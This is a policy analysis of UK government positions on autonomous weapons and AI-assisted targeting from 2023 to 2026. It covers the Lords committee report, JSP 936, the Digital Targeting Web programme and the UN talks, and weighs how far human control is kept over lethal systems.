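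Lord Fairfax tested this with a more difficult case, in which an enemy sends a swarm of perhaps 100,000 small drones and a British officer releases a defensive swarm whose drones decide for themselves how to fight it. He asked whether the order to release them was enough human involvement. Cartlidge stressed that the case was hypothetical, but thought such a system would "arguably" be compatible if its programming kept it within tight parameters. Neither he nor Lincoln said how tight the parameters would have to be.

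### The other recommendations and the government's answers

The government replied in February 2024. It accepted much of the committee's general advice, often by answering that the work was already under way, and was less willing to accept new limits. On the main points of policy, the exchange went as follows:

| The committee's request | The government's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human control at every stage, especially when selecting and attacking targets | Already committed to this; the controls depend on the weapon and the context | Existing policy |
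| Evidence that legal reviews can handle weapons that keep learning, with thresholds for a new review | Reviews are iterative and a material change may require another; no thresholds given | Existing process, to be adapted |
| Swift agreement on an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons | Existing humanitarian law is effective; talks should continue in the CCW | Not accepted |
| UK leadership towards a ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications | Humans will keep political control of nuclear weapons, "regardless of any use of AI" | Ban not accepted |
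| An independent committee to overhaul the buying of defence AI | Will consider outside expertise, possibly from an independent body | Left open |
| Standards for testing autonomous weapons | Existing processes are robust; will review and update them | Accepted in general terms |
| Time and information for Parliament to examine policy | Will keep engaging, and share secret matters through "appropriate mechanisms" | Accepted, without a new procedure |
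| Publication of the ethics panel's papers, and a wider remit covering weapons | Will publish minutes, membership and terms of reference; the remit already covers weapons | First part accepted |

In 2022 the Ministry had promised "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement". The government now promised "meaningful human control", a phrase used by campaigners, "exercised through context-appropriate human involvement". It took involvement to mean qualified people using their judgement to influence, direct or limit a system's behaviour at any point in its life. Some of these people may work far from those who deploy the weapon. Since the government treated control as the result of appropriate involvement, the new phrase added no separate requirement. The government said that a high-speed air defence system might warrant more autonomy than a weapon in a complex urban environment, but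 it set no minimum level of human involvement for either.

The committee had not set a minimum level of human control either. It described context-appropriate human control as "a difficult concept to define" and listed factors that affect it, including the operator's training and where and for how long the system operates. The committee missed an opportunity, since a minimum could have constrained the Ministry more than a definition of the weapons would.

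Weapons that learn after deployment would also make legal reviews harder. Lincoln told the committee that a weapon which learned to do something substantially different would have to be reviewed again. His colleague Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes said the Ministry was looking at how to carry out checks in the field, but was "probably not there yet". In its reply, the government acknowledged the difficulty but did not specify how much a weapon would have to change to need a new review.

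The disagreement over nuclear weapons was about how far AI may assist the people in charge. The committee feared that AI would leave leaders less time to decide, that hackers could corrupt it, and that people might mistake statistical correlations for facts. A promise of human political control does not remove these risks, because a leader who makes the final decision could still rely on a false warning.

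Lord Lisvane complained in the later debate that the government had accepted parliamentary accountability without showing how it would work. For example, the committee wanted annual figures for spending on defence AI, and the government replied that costs were hard to separate because AI is usually part of something larger. The Computer Weekly article *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI* reported that critics thought the response merely confirmed a course the government had already chosen.

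### The refusal to adopt a definition

The UK Government wrote that it did not intend to adopt an official definition "at this time". Its main concern was now the prospect of a treaty. It argued that people debating autonomous weapons tend to treat any official definition as the starting point for a ban on the weapons it describes. It called this a "threat to UK Defence interests", made worse by Russia's war in Ukraine. It said hostile states would use legal instruments to hold back responsible countries while ignoring the rules themselves. The government accepted that the committee did not intend this.

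The United States had used its official definition for more than a decade without this leading to a ban, which is evidence against the fear that a definition would lead to one. The UK had also referred to that definition in a joint paper at the UN. But the UK had already renounced "fully autonomous" weapons, which put it in a more awkward position than the United States. If it then defined them in words that included Phalanx, campaigners could reasonably ask why it would not support a treaty banning them. This is a good reason to reject the committee's wording or revise the pledge, but a weaker reason to leave the term undefined.

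The government also objected that the definition covered whatever a system "can" do, regardless of the controls on it. A drone capable of attacking alone would count as fully autonomous even if its operators had disabled that function. The criticism is fair, but the committee could have answered it by referring to the mode in which the forces use the weapon, and the government did not propose that amendment.

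### The debate of April 2024

The Lords debated the report on 19 April 2024. Lord Browne compared making policy without a definition to making a suit "for a man whose measurements are shrouded in secrecy". He argued that even a provisional definition would show what the government currently thought, which outsiders had to guess from NATO's definition of "autonomous". He noted that NATO's definition leaves words such as "goals" and "parameters" unexplained.

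Lord Clement-Jones connected the missing definition to the pledge, arguing that its absence "allows for the assertion" that the UK has no fully autonomous systems and plans none. This was the strongest argument for a definition, because nobody can check such a claim without knowing what the words mean. Phalanx would probably make the claim false under his own committee's wording, though he did not mention this. Lord Holmes of Richmond, who had served on the 2018 committee, wanted legislation and thought it hard to plan or make strategy without a meaningful definition. He pointed to IVF, where the Warnock commission had engaged the public on an alarming new technology and helped to make it an accepted part of life.

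Earl Attlee was "relaxed" about having no definition, since a definition might exclude unanticipated developments. He also gave an example to show why armed forces might want full autonomy despite its dangers. A drone finds enemy armoured vehicles parked in the open, with their crews sitting around campfires some distance away. An officer who has read that enemy morale is failing would realise that the unit has given up, but the drone might not. Yet if the enemy jams the link between drones and their operators, a country fighting for survival would have to let its drones attack on their own or risk losing.

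Lord Clement-Jones thought that Attlee had partly argued against himself, but a weapon can be dangerous and still be very hard to give up in a war. Attlee's example is more of a problem for the pledge than for a definition, because it suggests that a government might abandon the pledge under pressure. With a definition, Parliament could at least see when that had happened.

Lord Houghton did not speak against a definition, but he asked the government not to let "undue caution" slow progress, since many potential enemies would not accept the same constraints. He said the committee had come to see how closely the armed forces of "more civilised societies" already regulate lethal force. In his view, some witnesses had turned a "practical problem of battlefield management" into an ethical puzzle. These are reasons to keep the rules light, but commanders and weapon designers also benefit from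 knowing what the rules cover.

The Earl of Minto, replying for the government, again refused to adopt a definition. He said that humanitarian law already governed these weapons, so defining them would not "strengthen their lawful use", and that a swift international agreement would be "a gift to our adversaries". He repeated the pledge on fully autonomous weapons. He said the key safeguard was human involvement throughout a system's life, and promised that the Ministry would publish its governance, accountability and reporting mechanisms that year.

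## November 2024 to December 2026: applying the human-involvement test to AI targeting

In November 2024 the Ministry published its governance rules, as the Earl of Minto had promised, in Part 1 of Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. JSP 936 applies to all Ministry staff who develop or use AI, and covers software that recognises objects in surveillance footage, suggests courses of action or runs an autonomous vehicle. The document uses "must" for orders and "should" for recommendations.

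A project begins with an assessment of its ethical risks, and the rating determines who must approve it. Individual commands can approve projects with minor or moderate risks, while those with the most serious risks go to the second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers. AI used for "kinetic effects", meaning physical force, merits "special attention" but does not automatically reach a minister. The rating measures residual risk, the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. This is normal in risk management, but it means that a team confident in its human controls can give a weapon project a lower rating, so less senior people check whether that confidence is justified.

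The Ministry was more specific about human control than it had been in 2022. For every context in which the forces agree to use a system, staff must set out where people are involved and who is ultimately accountable, and must review both if the context changes. Teams must show that people remain "accountable for, and in control of, the effects" in every mode. They must also limit the system's behaviour, which may be by area, time or function. This partly met campaigners' 2022 request for limits on area and time, but a team can still choose which kind of limit to set and how strict to make it.

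The Ministry refused to list acceptable and unacceptable systems. It wrote that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does, and it expected developers could probably make most concepts comply. This reasoning has some merit, since the same drone may be safe to use over open sea and reckless to use over a city. But the Ministry did not rule out any combination of weapon and setting, as it could have done for an unsupervised weapon that targets people in a town.

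JSP 936 also brought back much of the 2017 definition. An autonomous system can again choose a course of action "without depending on human oversight and control", and its individual actions may be unpredictable. However, the system no longer has to understand higher-level intent, as it did in 2017, and only has to be "capable of acting on high-level goal-setting" by its operators.

The aircraft that hunts tanks over a desert was not autonomous under the 2017 definition, but it probably is under the 2024 wording if its operators give it a goal and it determines which vehicles to attack and how. The Ministry did not connect the new wording to the pledge, and it still did not define a fully autonomous weapon.

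In a cover note, the Ministry called JSP 936 "the aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that could not yet comply had to understand the risk and plan how to comply.

### The senior officers' first reports

By October 2025, 17 defence organisations, from the Army to the Hydrographic Office, had each nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee the rules and report on them every year. In *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), which summarises the first set of statements, the Ministry of Defence judged implementation to be at "a formative stage". More than half the organisations had introduced ethics guidance and training, but a shortage of qualified staff was the biggest problem across all the statements. The Ministry wrote that turning policy into guidance for particular uses "remains an ongoing task". A member of the Lords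 had asked Baroness Goldie for such guidance three years earlier.

The summary provides little evidence about weapons. The senior officers do not test or certify systems, and the Ministry named no weapon and gave no risk ratings. The summary's finding that governance "matches the level of AI activity" relies on the organisations' own accounts.

The Ministry made one attempt to explain context-appropriate human involvement. It tied the need for people to intervene to the legal obligations of their role, whether they develop, check or use a system. On this reading, people must be involved as much as their own legal duties require. This is more definite than the 2022 wording but narrower, because the 2022 policy drew limits from ethics as well as law.

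### How a target passes through the Digital Targeting Web

The Digital Targeting Web is the hardest case for these rules so far. It is a programme to connect the forces' sensors, decision-makers and weapons through shared data and AI. The Ministry announced it in May 2025, according to *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a November 2026 paper by Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank. In June, the Strategic Defence Review pledged more than £1 billion for it. The government committed to a "minimum viable product" in 2026 and a targeting web in 2027. RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web* describes the programme as a broad idea that unifies separate targeting capabilities across the services.

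The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), which briefs MPs and peers, gave two hypothetical examples in May 2026. In the first, a warship detects drones approaching a British base on an island and destroys some of them. Data about the threat passes automatically to a headquarters, where people confirm it and order an RAF jet to shoot down the rest.

In POST's second example, a radar detects a suspected enemy tank and a commander learns that a reconnaissance drone is close enough to check. The drone confirms the tank's position, and the system matches the tank to the best weapon nearby. The example ends before anyone approves an attack, although approval is the step that matters most for the 2022 policy. It is only an illustration, however, and POST elsewhere calls the web "a decision support system for human operators".

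The Ministry of Defence's own requirements are more detailed. *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026*, released on 20 March 2026, lists problems for companies to solve. The Ministry asks for software that automatically identifies targets from every available source and presents them to users. In one scenario, AI ranks the targets by risk and mission objectives, recommends what to do and redirects drones to keep watch. Human operators then "validate AI outputs" and ensure compliance with the rules of engagement.

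The Ministry also writes in the Challenge Book that people must stay in the loop, "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". Read literally, this means the machine would take the decisions. The intended meaning is probably that AI should do the augmenting, since people validate the results in the scenario below that line. The wording is still unfortunate in a document that tells suppliers what to build.

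The Army's contribution is Project Asgard, a digital system to help soldiers find and attack targets from much further away. The Army took a prototype to Estonia in 2025 for NATO's Exercise Hedgehog. A reporter who attended a press briefing that July described AI fire-control software and "semi-autonomous target recommendation tools", as quoted in Drone Wars UK's *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI*. Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* reports that the Ministry also sought companies to develop AI for the "Decide" element of Army targeting, and that 26 won contracts.

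"Decide" can cover very different kinds of help from software. Software that plots radar tracks on a map leaves the choice of target to the officer, but software that cuts fifty possible targets to one and recommends a weapon has done much of the choosing before the officer sees anything. The Ministry warned in 2018 that this could produce an illusion of human decision.

The timetable has become less clear. In December 2025 the defence minister Luke Pollard said the Ministry had no target date for full implementation, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Military Intelligence* (2025). In January 2026 he said the first version would digitise "selected targeting processes", according to Parallel Parliament's *Military Intelligence* (2026). The UK Commando Force tested an early version in Norway. In March an air vice-marshal told the defence publisher Janes to expect an "incremental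 uplift" by the end of 2026.

Funding depended on the Defence Investment Plan, which the government released in the summer of 2026 after long delays. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) reports that the defence secretary, John Healey, resigned around the same time, and that Wes Streeting soon replaced Healey's successor, Dan Jarvis. Janes puts spending on the web and its underlying "digital backbone" at £17 billion or more between 2030 and 2035. That figure is a poor guide to the cost of targeting alone, because the backbone also provides data sharing and cloud computing for the rest of the armed forces.

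### "Autonomous by default, human by exception"

On 13 November 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism published slides for suppliers that contained the phrase "autonomous by default, human by exception". This sounds like the reverse of the Challenge Book's scenario, in which people validate the AI's proposals. How much this matters depends on which tasks the phrase covers. Few people would object to software that moves data between headquarters by default, or chooses which drone should look at a road. If the default also covers approving attacks, people would step in only when the software prompted them or somebody noticed a mistake.

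The web's core team had already adopted another principle about speed. According to UK Defence Journal, RUSI researchers singled out its statement that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo" and not constrain it. Getting legal advice to commanders faster is sensible, but some attacks should wait while a lawyer or an analyst takes another look, which cannot happen if safeguards are never allowed to cause delay.

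RUSI's researchers support the project, and Sylvia thinks it has strong foundations. In RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (August 2026), Robert Tollast, Sylvia and Matthew Savill recommend keeping robust legal and ethical safeguards as targeting speeds up. Drone Wars is much more hostile, and its director, Chris Cole, told Computer Weekly that faster targeting erodes human oversight and "will inevitably mean more civilian casualties". "Inevitably" is too strong, because better information can also prevent mistaken attacks. His worry about oversight is easier to support. POST cites a Ukrainian government claim that DELTA, Ukraine's comparable system, supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025, or one every 43 seconds at the peak. Many teams share the work, but few can have long to examine each target.

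The Ministry's AI Ethics Advisory Panel would have been an obvious place to discuss the slides. It had met ten times by October 2025, but its last meeting was in December of that year, three months before the Ministry published the Challenge Book. The government had told the Lords committee in 2024 that the panel's remit already covered weapons, but that remit was of little use if the panel did not meet while the Ministry was designing its main AI targeting programme.

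### Would the web breach the 2022 policy?

The 2022 requirement for human involvement applies to weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The web attacks nothing by itself, so the Ministry of Defence can fairly call it decision support. But once it connects a radar, targeting software and a missile launcher, the combination can identify, select and attack targets, even if no single part can do all three. The Ministry allows for this in JSP 936, which says it expects developers to achieve human control either in a system itself or in the wider "system of systems".

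The web complies if a person approves every attack, with enough time and information to refuse. It may also comply without that approval, because the Ministry accepts control through parameters that people set beforehand. For example, a commander could allow the web to shoot down any drone that comes within ten kilometres of a base during the next hour, which is close to the Ministry's own example of a ship under missile attack. If the commander instead told it to destroy all enemy artillery in a province until further notice, the commander would still have set parameters, but could not know who would be standing near the guns a week later. It is hard to see how the Ministry could call this involvement appropriate.

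Whether the web breaches the policy therefore depends on a few facts about how the forces will use it:

| Fact | Would suggest compliance | Would suggest a breach |
|---|---|---|
| What runs "by default" | Data sharing and the direction of sensors | Attacks, without tight limits |
| Limits set in advance | A short period, a small area and targets that are easy to recognise | An open-ended mission among civilians |
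| The operator's position | Time and evidence to reject a recommendation | Little choice except to agree |
| Accountability | A named person for each context of use | Several people, each relying on someone else's check |

The Challenge Book settles none of these points, and the Ministry acknowledged in it that classification limited the detail. The legal reviews of UK weapons are also unpublished. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since an enemy who knew a weapon's limits could stay just outside them. But the Ministry would reveal little by stating whether a person must approve attacks by default, or by publishing the programme's ethical risk rating. Without such facts, the slides are a reason to suspect that the web could breach the policy but do not establish that it will.

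The pledge is even less likely to be an obstacle, because under the Ministry's 2022 air power doctrine it does not cover a system with any human involvement, even if a person only switches the web on.

Barrientos reported in *UK Military Looks At Allowing Lethal Strikes With Zero Human Intervention* that the government still insisted it did not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons. In the same week, the armed forces minister, Al Carns, suggested that exceptional circumstances might require removing people from targeting decisions. Barrientos took this as a hint of looser rules, but Carns may have been describing the existing ones, which already cover cases like the ship under attack. Carns would have changed the policy only if he had accepted attacks without adequate limits, or extended the exception to settings where prior limits could not protect civilians.

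### The UK position at the United Nations

At the UN, the government has maintained its 2022 preference for agreed norms over a new treaty, with the CCW as the main forum. It voted for General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons in December 2023 and December 2024. The first asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, and the second arranged consultations in New York. Neither committed the UK to a treaty, so supporting them required little compromise.

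On 21 November 2026 the members of the CCW agreed to begin drafting rules. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that experts have two years to write a text and that governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The CCW works by consensus, so the UK could have blocked the decision but did not. In February 2024 the UK government had rejected the Lords committee's call for swift agreement on an international instrument. It has now accepted a process that may produce one, although it remains free to argue for a non-binding text.

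The drafting will also make it harder to leave autonomous weapons undefined, because negotiators cannot write rules without describing the weapons the rules cover. If they use a functional definition, the UK will have to accept that the definition includes Phalanx or ask for an exception.

### The 2017 forecast against events

In 2017 the Ministry forecast that fully autonomous systems were unlikely to exist "for many years, if at all". In July 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone reportedly killed three Ukrainian civilians. Barrientos writes that Ukraine also has drones that hunt military targets without human confirmation.

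The Russian drone counts as autonomous under the functional definition if it selected and attacked its target without further human intervention after launch, which is presumably what "fully autonomous" means in this case. It would then also be fully autonomous under the Lords committee's definition. Under the 2017 definition it counts as autonomous only if it understood its commanders' intent, and under the 2022 air power doctrine it is not fully autonomous, since people presumably programmed and launched it. The answer is less clear under JSP 936. The drone would be autonomous if it pursued a goal and chose among ways to reach it, but might be merely automated if it followed a fixed program to attack the first matching shape.

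The Ministry's forecast therefore still holds under its own definition, but only because that definition excludes a drone that can find and kill people by itself. Even under that definition, the forecast looks less certain than it did, because software that takes instructions in ordinary language and works out the steps is now in everyday use.

The Ministry's 2011 prediction about the growing abilities of automated systems has held up better than its 2017 claim that commanders were unlikely to want systems that could limit their own decision-making. In the Challenge Book, the Ministry asks for AI that finds targets, ranks them and recommends a response, because it wants to decide faster than its enemies.
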